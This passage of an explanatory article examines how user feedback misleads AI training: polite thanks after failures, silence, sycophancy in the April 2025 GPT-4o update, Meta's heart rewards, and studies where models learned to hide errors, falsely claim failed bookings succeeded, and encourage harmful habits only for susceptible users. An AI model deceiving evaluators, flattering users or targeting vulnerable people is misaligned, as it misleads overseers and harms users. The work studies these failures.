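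The sorting is reasonably accurate. A separate model checked parts of real messages and agreed with 83% to 85% of the labels, depending on the type. Of 500 parts that the method had classed as Null, the checker flagged 62 as containing a Fix or a Spec, so the method missed some usable corrections.

Li and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from the data behind *WILDREWARD* and compared the results with self-distillation from the whole reply, the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were:

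| Test | Before training | Whole reply | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.6 | 79.8 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 44.5 | 41.8 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.3 | 60.5 | 62.2 |
| Preferred to the logged answer | 77.4 | 75.7 | 78.8 |

Separating the parts improved three of the four scores and left the fourth almost unchanged. The last row should be read with some caution because the judge was the *WILDREWARD* reward model, which learned from labels made in the same way as the training data. If some of those labels record a correction as approval, the judge may repeat the error.

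In Li and colleagues' comparison, training on the whole reply lowered every score, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had found improvements with the same model. Li and colleagues were testing a competing method on different conversations, and trained only a small set of added parameters. Either the data or the set-up could explain the disagreement. Until someone repeats both experiments under the same conditions, it isn't clear that training on whole replies reliably helps.

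Real feedback is also harder to use than simulated feedback. In the logs that Li and colleagues examined, a language model rated 97.0% of simulated users' first reactions as fully usable, meaning relevant, specific, actionable and clear about why there was a problem, but only 50.4% of real users' first reactions. A method that learns quickly from simulated users may therefore get much less usable feedback after release, and more vague complaints that could be misread as approval.

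## Politeness, silence and failures the user cannot see

People often thank an assistant that has failed them, as they might thank a shop clerk who couldn't find their size. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model trains nightly on such reactions.

### Learning overnight from shoppers

Most of the experiments use Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in a simulated online store called WebShop. Each day the model gets 30 shopping requests. For each one, it searches and clicks until it buys something or runs out of its 15 steps. WebShop scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request, and Kongsilp counts anything below 0.5 as a failure. A simulated user then reacts in words. A judge decides which attempts to use for overnight training, which makes the model more likely to repeat them.

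Kongsilp ran this cycle 127 times, including a few runs on a customer-service test, and mainly varied the judge. Apart from a short pilot, runs lasted from two weeks to a year. The score for a WebShop run is the average reward, out of 100, on 50 requests that the model never practised.

When attempts were judged by their true outcomes, scores rose from about 13 to 63 in two weeks. No real product has access to those outcomes, so these runs serve as an upper bound. When the model judged its own attempts, its score reached 55 after one week but fell back to 27 after two. Showing it the user's words as well didn't help, and the score was 23.

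Nearly all of the improvement came from learning to finish a purchase. Before training, the model bought something on 19% of the test requests. After two weeks of being rewarded according to the true outcome, it bought something on 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. In runs that collapsed, the model had almost stopped buying.

### Thanks for trying

Kongsilp next built a separate classifier to judge attempts from the user's reaction. It receives the request, the user's next action and the user's words, but never the purchase. It outputs 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one thing missing), 0 (wrong) or "unclear". Attempts that score 100 or 80 become training examples, scores of 20 and 0 lead to a retry, and unclear reactions are ignored. The nightly training doesn't update the classifier, so the shopping model can't change how its work is judged.

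There were three versions. Version 1 learned from the satisfaction labels in the data behind *WILDREWARD*. Version 2 learned to copy the judgments of a much larger model. Version 3 first asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result at all, and gives a score only if it is. The versions treat some reactions very differently:

| Reaction | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
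| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "Ok, that works" | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| "I said size 9" | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| "I guess that'll do" | 100 | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" | 100 | Often approval | Unclear |

Version 1's mistakes did little harm because the simulated user in that experiment used one plain sentence for each outcome and never thanked the model for a failure. Version 1's runs averaged 40 after two weeks.

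For version 2, Kongsilp wrote a more realistic user. If the model bought nothing, this user gave up half the time, often politely. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57 after two weeks. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after one night and never recovered. In one of them, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5, and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. Version 2 gave this attempt the top score, so the model trained on it.

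Each collapsed run had learned from only one to three such attempts on the first night. A rough estimate shows why they were so likely. An untrained model that buys something 19% of the time leaves about 24 of the day's 30 shoppers with nothing, and about 12 of them give up. In a later test, version 2 misread 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as success. At that rate, the 12 give-ups would produce about two false lessons on the first night, when these runs had at most six lessons in total. Once the model stops buying, about 15 shoppers give up each day, and the classifier keeps producing false lessons with no successes to outweigh them.

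Version 3 misread 6 of the same 589 give-ups and polite complaints (1.0%), compared with 93 for version 2. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the upper bound of 63. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single misread give-up on the first night. By the same arithmetic, a run with version 3 has about an 11% chance of learning at least one false lesson that night, so the chance that at least one of five runs does so is nearly even.

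The improvement from 15.8% to 1.0% probably overstates how well version 3 would do with unfamiliar users. Kongsilp built it after seeing version 2 fail, and its labelling guide includes an example almost identical to the loafer shopper's message. Polite dissatisfaction is also hard for larger models to recognise. The model that labelled the training data had written some of the reactions, but it classified half of its own politely unhappy messages as approval.

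### Clean lessons, but too few

Waiting for a clear verdict also discards real approval. Version 3 recognised 59% of plain acceptances, such as "ok, thanks", compared with 70% for version 2. Its four surviving runs learned from only 10% to 13% of their successful attempts, or about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 a day in runs judged by the true outcome.

Failures made up only 2% to 10% of these lessons over 60 days. Even so, the four runs fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, while the upper bound stayed at 62. A shortage of lessons may be the cause, but version 1's runs mostly kept their gains for two weeks with no more than seven lessons. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

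Over two weeks, runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81 across 97 runs, and −0.61 without the runs judged by the true outcome. Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

The first night gives better evidence, since every run starts at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs that used a classifier, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night. Six of those seven ended between 0 and 3, and none of the other 13 ended in that range.

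### When the customer cannot check the result

WebShop's simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. In Kongsilp's last experiment, the customer couldn't see the database in which the model changed bookings and orders. The model practised on airline and retail customer service tasks from a test called τ²-bench, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer. The test checked the final state of the database to see whether the model had done the task.

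Version 3 accepted 444 conversations in these runs, and 80% of them were failures. In one, a customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. The classifier had classified the thanks correctly, since the customer was sincere and didn't know about the failure.

Before any training, Kongsilp had compared the classifier's verdicts with the true outcomes of 292 conversations:

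| Type of task | Approval after a completed task | Approval after a failed task | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 50% | 6% | 8.3 |
| Airline | 6% | 30% | 0.2 |

Approval was good evidence of success in retail, but in the airline tasks customers approved of failures five times as often as successes. This may be because the right response to some airline requests is to refuse them, and a customer who has just been denied a refund has little reason to say thanks.

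Even in retail, many of the lessons would come from failed tasks if the model rarely succeeded. If it completed 10 of 100 retail tasks, about five of those 10 customers would approve, and so would about five of the 90 whose tasks failed. About half of the lessons would then be successes, which is still far better than the model's usual 10%. Across the airline and retail tasks together, the classifier was much worse at selecting successes. One run of the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 17% of its practice tasks in the first five days, so a set of lessons with 20% successes was hardly better than conversations picked at random.

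The larger model's success rate on new airline tasks fell from 25% to 2% over 30 days of learning from customers when a classifier judged success. It rose from 28% to 35% when training used the true outcome instead. But success over all the test tasks fell in both conditions, from 23% to 4% with the classifier and from 23% to 13% with the true outcome, so customers' thanks for failed tasks can't explain the whole decline. About three quarters of the training examples in the true-outcome condition came from airline tasks, which may have narrowed the model's skills. Each condition had only three runs, and there were no runs without training for comparison.

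All of these results come from one author's experiments with very small models and simulated users, usually with three to five runs per condition. A larger model that learns from thousands of conversations a night would probably not collapse because of one polite shopper. It could still learn from many customers' sincere thanks for work that failed, because even a better feedback classifier can't detect a failure the customer didn't know about.

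Real users have the same problem when they can't see what software is doing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared. A user who looked only at the tidy desktop might have given a thumbs-up.

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to advise simulated shoppers who couldn't see the products' details. They scored the true value of each outcome as −1 if the shopper bought something that lacked a required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at a good price. When shoppers rated the advice straight away, their satisfaction rose during training while the average true value fell below zero. In one example, the assistant told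 a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

Liang and colleagues then showed the shoppers a simulated outcome before they gave a rating, such as whether the television they bought really had 8K. Satisfaction and true value now rose together, and the resulting assistant also did better with real people in an online study. This can only help with failures that the outcome reveals. A shopper who learns that a television has 8K still doesn't know whether the shop had a cheaper one.

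### What silence means

Most users never tell an assistant whether its answers were good or bad. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used AI models to examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection, and the models found a failure in about 63% of them. Users gave no open sign of a problem in 79% of the failed conversations. The failure was plainly visible in what the user wrote in only 12%, and the rest were mixed.

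Many of these users had little chance to complain, because 63% of all the conversations contained only one message from the user. In longer conversations, about half of the failures were invisible. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly without explanation. But people also leave when they have what they came for, so a system that treated every departure as a complaint would count some satisfied users as dissatisfied.

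The meaning of silence depends partly on the person's habits. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, had people train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a field. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 227 sessions with volunteers, Loftin and colleagues found these habits:

| Usual response to a correct move | Usual response to a wrong move | Sessions |
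|---|---|---|
| Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Reward | Nothing | 125 |
| Nothing | Punishment | 6 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 3 |

For the 125 reward-focused sessions, silence usually meant that the move was wrong. For the six punishment-focused ones, it usually meant that the move was right. The researchers describe this with three numbers for each trainer: the chance s₊ of staying silent after a move that seems correct, the chance s₋ of staying silent after one that seems wrong, and the chance ε of misjudging the move. Then

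P(silence, if correct) = (1 − ε) × s₊ + ε × s₋

P(silence, if wrong) = ε × s₊ + (1 − ε) × s₋

Suppose a trainer teaching a dog misjudges 10% of its moves and stays silent after 10% of moves that seem correct and 90% of those that seem wrong. Silence then follows 18% of correct moves and 82% of wrong ones. The dog can move in four directions, so before any feedback a given direction has a 25% chance of being correct. After silence from this trainer, the chance drops to about 7%. If the trainer has the opposite habits, silence raises it to about 60%. A learning program that mistakes one kind of trainer for the other will therefore treat silence as evidence for a move when it is evidence against it, or the reverse.

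The program can work out a trainer's habits from situations where explicit feedback has already shown which move is correct. If the trainer tends to stay silent after moves known to be wrong, silence probably means "wrong" elsewhere too. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues report in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* that a program using this method learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for one that ignored silence.

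Many of these volunteers had trained dogs, which commonly involves rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour. Among paid participants recruited online, about 86% of sessions used both reward and punishment, and only 11% were reward-focused.

People using an ordinary product haven't agreed to train anything, and most of them rarely react. If someone responds to 1% of good answers and 3% of bad ones, they are silent after 99% of the good answers and 97% of the bad ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.02, so their silence is almost no evidence either way.

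The way a person gives feedback can also change as the system improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes an experiment with a virtual dog whose behaviour was scripted. People tended to give positive feedback for the dog's first step in the final round if its earlier behaviour had been bad, and negative feedback for the same step otherwise. Earlier studies had also found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because they come to expect good behaviour or simply get tired.

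### Leaving a search without clicking

People sometimes find what they need on a search results page and leave without clicking on anything. Someone who searches for the weather in New York, for example, may just read the temperature at the top of the results. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, call this "good abandonment". Engineers long misread this silence, generally taking a search without clicks as a sign of failure.

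The three Google researchers sampled searches that people had followed with neither a click nor another search within 24 hours. They then judged how many a results page could have answered by itself:

| Country | Mobile | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper bounds because the researchers judged each search by its wording and couldn't ask whether the person was satisfied. When they checked Google's results, the page clearly or possibly contained the answer for about 70% of these searches on mobile and 56% on PC.

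Counting every missing click as a failure would penalise a search engine for showing the temperature on its results page. An engine trained on clicks could learn to leave it out so that people had to open a weather site. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams and colleagues (2016) point out that most measures of satisfaction have this problem because they rely on clicks and on the time people spend on the pages they open.

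It would also be wrong to count every search that ends without a click as a success, since someone who searches for free ringtones and leaves without clicking hasn't got a ringtone. An engineer can use the type of request to separate some of these cases, but not all. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012), which asked searchers why they had left, found that satisfaction was a common reason but that about one in five departures had nothing to do with satisfaction.

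### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In RLHF, an evaluator may have to interpret silence from the software. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs programs while the evaluator sees only a log of the results. If the log doesn't mention a program, the assistant may have skipped it, or tried to install it, failed and hidden the error message.

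Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators compare logs by estimating what probably happened. RLHF then rewards each log by its apparent value:

apparent value = sum of P(event, given the log) × true value of the event

Suppose a working installation is worth +6, skipping it 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −7, because the user will have trouble finding out what went wrong. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. When the log doesn't mention the program, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant skipped it. The apparent value of that log is 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7, which gives these averages:

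| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the program | 0 | −0.7 |
| Installs it and shows errors | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Installs it and hides errors | −0.5 | +2.65 |

Hiding errors has the lowest true value and the highest apparent value, so RLHF trains the assistant to do it. RLHF would favor showing errors only if the evaluator believed that more than 5/7 (about 71%) of missing entries were hidden failures. The reward for a hidden failure is much too high even though the evaluator's preferences are honest and the reward model learns them correctly.

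Distrust of missing log entries can cause a different problem. Suppose another program leaves no log entry when it installs correctly, unless the assistant asks for a long report that annoys the evaluator. A success without the report is worth +5, a success with it +4, and skipping the program 0. An evaluator who thinks there is only a 30% chance that a missing entry means success will value a missing entry at 1.5, below the +4 for a success with the report. RLHF then trains the assistant to produce the report, although the evaluator would be better off without it.

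Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation, in which the policy makes the evaluator overestimate the results more than they otherwise would. The second is overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices real performance so that the evaluator underestimates the results less. They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly the best over one that is. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

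The theorem describes what RLHF rewards when it has unlimited comparisons, so it doesn't show how often real chatbots behave this way. It also requires the evaluator to have wrong beliefs about the assistant. An evaluator who knew exactly how often the assistant hid errors could give correct feedback on average without seeing the errors. But the assistant's behaviour changes during training, so an evaluator who was right to trust missing entries at first may be wrong to do so later.

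If developers know what evaluators believe when they see each log, they can include those beliefs in the reward model. Lang and colleagues tested this method in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. It found the best policy in three of them, though in one of those it did so by luck. The method can't always work, because successful installations look the same in the log whether or not the assistant hid errors, so comparing logs can't reveal how much the evaluator would mind a success with hidden errors. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings based on the log with fewer expensive ones in which the evaluator can see everything that happened.

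## Complaints about good answers and praise for bad ones

Recording every complaint as negative and every sign of approval as positive would be a simple fix for many of the errors so far, but it would work badly when people complain about an answer because it was unwelcome. It works for "I said size 9" because the shopper knows better than the store which size they asked for.

Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant whether they can knock down the wall between the kitchen and the living room. They are hoping for a yes, but whether a yes is a good answer depends on the wall:

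| | Homeowner is pleased | Homeowner is displeased |
|---|---|---|
| **Good answer** | "Yes", and the wall only divides the rooms | "No", and the wall holds up the floor above |
| **Bad answer** | "Yes", and the wall holds up the floor above | "No", and the wall only divides the rooms |

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down shows whether the homeowner was pleased, but training requires knowing whether the answer was right. Ignoring complaints wouldn't help, since some of the displeased homeowners got a wrong answer.

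Approval can be evidence of a good answer and still mislead training. Suppose homeowners ask an assistant whether they can safely remove a wall, and 70% of the walls are safe to remove. The assistant is right about 80% of walls of either kind, and homeowners give a thumbs-up to 90% of yeses and 30% of noes. Correct answers then get a thumbs-up 72% of the time and wrong ones 48%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But the assistant can get the most approval, 90%, by always saying yes, which would make it right about only 70% of walls and wrong about every wall that isn't safe to remove.

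Average accuracy can improve at first even as the assistant makes more dangerous mistakes. If training doubles the odds that the assistant says yes for each wall, the share of correct answers rises from 80% to 82%, because most of the walls can be removed. Meanwhile, the share of load-bearing walls that it approves for demolition rises from 20% to 33%.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update that finished rolling out on April 25 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a milder example. A user asked mockingly whether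 a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

The update combined several changes, including to the model's memory and the freshness of its data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

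OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights, but this can happen even when each change is small, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.25 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's score. Any one change leaves the honest answer 0.15 ahead, but all three together put it 0.05 behind, so training starts to favour flattery.

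OpenAI correctly counted a thumbs-up for an answer and a thumbs-down against it, and notes that a thumbs-down usually does mean something went wrong. The error arose because these ratings measure whether a person liked an answer, not whether it was good for them.

Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared questions instead of live users. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models discourage it.

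OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. The small group that tried the update seemed to like it. But the test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so, like the new reward, it would favor a version that had learned to win approval.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also found it too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

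Complaints about the flattery began right after the release. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that previous version was also one of the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying".

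OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and let some users try new versions early. It also said concerns about a model's behaviour could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. That change would have mattered most in April, when the testers and the A/B test disagreed.

These promises mostly concern the decision to release a model, not the reward used to train it. On the reward, OpenAI said in its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

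### Return visits and flattery

Companies often judge long-term satisfaction by whether people come back. Return visits exposed the Bing bug described earlier, but not the problem with GPT-4o. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the version that OpenAI later withdrew.

The difference is probably that a person with useless search results knows the search has failed, which gives them a reason to leave. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant has no such reason until the business fails.

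OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company has changed how it uses feedback and cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about how much time they spend. OpenAI still tracks how often people return, and treats this as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful. Its own April update is a counterexample to that inference.

Frequent use may not even mean that a person is doing well. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, a company that treated their visits as a sign of satisfaction would misjudge these users.

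In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating than GPT-4o, and psychiatrists who compared the two found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was colder, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. An engineer who recorded all these complaints as negative reward would push the model back towards GPT-4o, but could miss a real fault by ignoring them, because a safe answer can also be needlessly cold.

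OpenAI was under commercial pressure to respond. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. According to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Altman told employees in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. The earlier shift towards these signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but it had also produced what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" increase in daily users. Altman reportedly believes OpenAI has dealt with the worst effects.

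The Decoder, citing The Information, goes further and says that engagement measures were taking precedence in the final stage of training, with daily logins as the goal. This account is second-hand and doesn't show how much weight OpenAI gives to approval or what other rewards now balance it.

OpenAI doesn't always give in to complaints. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was about to retire GPT-4o despite protests, although earlier protests had saved the model. Some of the protesters disliked the personality of OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI said 0.1% of its users still used GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimated to be about 100,000 people. The protests show how attached users were to the model, but not whether it was good for them.

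### Training for hearts

Meta has published much more detailed results from training on approval. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts as a reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

The researchers chose hearts partly because their meaning seemed clear and partly because they were correlated with return visits. When the share of messages a person hearted on their first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. This doesn't show that answers that earn hearts bring people back, because people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

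Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that there were enough to learn from. The other 90% had no heart and all counted as negative examples, though most of those users had probably just not reacted.

The reward model predicted user approval well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on users. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals because users rarely reward them. Removing unsafe examples from its training data helped only slightly.

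Han and colleagues then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They kept the first two weights fixed, varied the third, and tested each version on at least a million messages from users:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
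| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The last two columns come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts. The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The replies had become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may most need an honest answer.

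The goodbyes arose because the reward model treated approval of a conversation as approval of its farewell. Users often give a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The version with the largest weight repeatedly said "Bye!" to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

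A reward for longer conversations would have the opposite effect, pushing a chatbot to delay goodbyes as the companion apps do. Neither reward depends on whether the person had finished.

Han and colleagues limited the problem by reducing the weight on hearts. They saw no repetitive goodbyes at a weight of 0.1, although the share of replies containing "bye" had already almost tripled. Their idea for future work, to count predicted hearts only if the helpfulness score is high enough, is more promising. Replying "Bye!" to an unclear question would then earn nothing for its charm, which can make up for unhelpfulness when the rewards are added together.

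In the homeowner's case, if a separate check first ruled out wrong answers about the wall, approval could still help choose between a blunt "no" and a kind one that suggests a wide doorway instead. The check would have to be independent of approval, because people who hadn't inspected the wall might also rate the mistaken yes as more helpful.

### Misleading only some users

A system trained on approval can also learn to treat people differently according to what they reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate users. They repeatedly updated a small, safety-trained Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with KTO, the method Liu and colleagues had used on praise and criticism.

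The researchers set up four kinds of conversation in which a bad answer could win approval:

| Conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | Encourage the habit |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking software fails out of sight | Claim that the booking succeeded |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
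| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

In these experiments, a bad answer could get any user's approval. Williams and colleagues then made the conversations about harmful habits more realistic by having most users give sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and behave properly with the rest. It could recognise the 2% from background information about each user. At first this information included a hint that they were gullible, but the result was the same without it.

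A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the 98% approve only of sensible advice and the 2% approve only of encouragement:

| What the model does | Approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 98% |
| Encourages everyone | 2% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 100% |

The last approach earns the most reward, and it is hard to notice because almost everyone gets good advice. When such users made up 2% of the users in training, the model scored about the same on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

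The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly, but the models did better on the public tests and so looked safer than they were.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful answers before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. With the obvious lies filtered out, this less obvious tactic became the best way to avoid a thumbs-down.

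These results depend on simulated users that the researchers designed to reward bad answers. Williams and colleagues say that one of their set-ups, which involves advice on trying something harmful, is unrealistic. The experiments show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. Probably at least a few people in a hundred would sometimes reward bad advice. Using paid labellers offers some protection, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge it.

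The GPT-4o update came five months later and reached real users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show that GPT-4o had learned to single out vulnerable people, or that the thumbs reward caused the harm. Altman began receiving worrying emails in March, before the update.

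We can learn little from an average about the people most at risk. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people. In an A/B test with 10,000 users, the same rate would mean seven people. Their reactions would barely change the average, and some of them might approve of the answers that were harming them.

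### Deliberate abuse of the buttons

Some people press feedback buttons to change how a system behaves rather than to rate an answer. Williams and colleagues list this as one reason user feedback is unreliable, since a person who wants a chatbot to behave harmfully can reward it for doing so. The users who praised successful jailbreaks may have had the same effect without intending to. Han and colleagues also describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial. They left such examples in the training data and relied on the safety reward to counteract them.

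Feedback is easier to abuse when sincere reactions are rare. If users give hearts to 0.1% of answers, 10,000 answers to the same question receive about ten hearts. Fifty people who agreed to reward a false answer would outnumber the sincere users five to one. A safety reward might penalize dangerous instructions, but probably not a false claim that a local restaurant had failed a hygiene inspection, because nothing about the wording is unsafe.

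A developer can limit how much any one account counts and check whether an unusual number of reactions support the same claim. But a group can get around the limit by using many accounts, and the check can also flag an honest crowd reacting to the same thing at once.

Social networks can also let a reaction mainly affect the feed of the person who gave it, as described earlier. In a chatbot, this would stop a small group from changing everyone's answers, but it would also give people more power to train the chatbot to mislead them. The homeowner who gives every yes a thumbs-up would get more yeses, including when asking about the wall that holds up the floor. Williams and colleagues warn that users could do this by accident, by teaching a model harmful behaviour that appears only with people who match their profile.

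## How to detect a signal with the wrong sign

To find out whether a signal has the wrong sign, a developer needs to check it against something outside the feedback, such as users' answers to a direct question or a change that certainly makes the product worse. Which errors the developer finds depends on which check they use.

### Asking a random sample of users

A platform can ask "Was this post worth your time?" after a random sample of posts, then compare the answers with what the same people did. The sample should be random because a small share of users often produces most of the engagement, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

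Analysts should make the comparison separately for each type of content and each group of users. Suppose a platform collects 10,000 answers:

| Posts | Answers | Satisfied | Satisfied readers who replied | Dissatisfied readers who replied | Correlation of replying with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 9,000 | 70% | 6% | 3% | +0.06 |
| Politics | 1,000 | 50% | 4% | 10% | −0.12 |
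| All | 10,000 | 68% | 5.9% | 4.1% | +0.04 |

Across all posts, a reply is weak evidence that the reader was satisfied, but on political posts it is evidence that the reader was dissatisfied. The overall figure doesn't show this because most of the answers are about hobbies.

For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs roughly

number of answers = 8 / r²

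Detecting a correlation of −0.12 takes about 550 answers. A survey with 1,000 answers in total would include only about 100 on politics and could easily miss the problem.

Few people respond to surveys, so the platform has to invite many more people than the number of answers it needs. On one video platform, fewer than 2% of users clicked on a satisfaction questionnaire, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026). At a 2% response rate, getting 550 answers about politics would take 27,500 invitations on political posts, or 275,000 if the platform spread them over all posts.

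Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Twenty types of content and ten groups of users give 200 correlations, and about five would look significantly negative by chance even if all the true correlations were zero. Analysts should retest the suspicious correlations on new answers.

Because a ranking system chooses between posts, analysts should also sort posts by their predicted number of replies and check whether readers of the top posts are more satisfied. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) suggests a similar check on product changes. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower survey scores, the platform may need to rely less on engagement.

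Asking people about particular posts helps, because a change in ranking rarely has a measurable effect on their satisfaction with a whole platform. Cunningham and colleagues quote a Facebook document that describes measures of overall satisfaction as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

The wording of a survey also affects the result. Platforms have found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube once used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Some platforms tried different wordings until the answers correlated with quality measures they already had, which makes the survey a weaker check on those measures.

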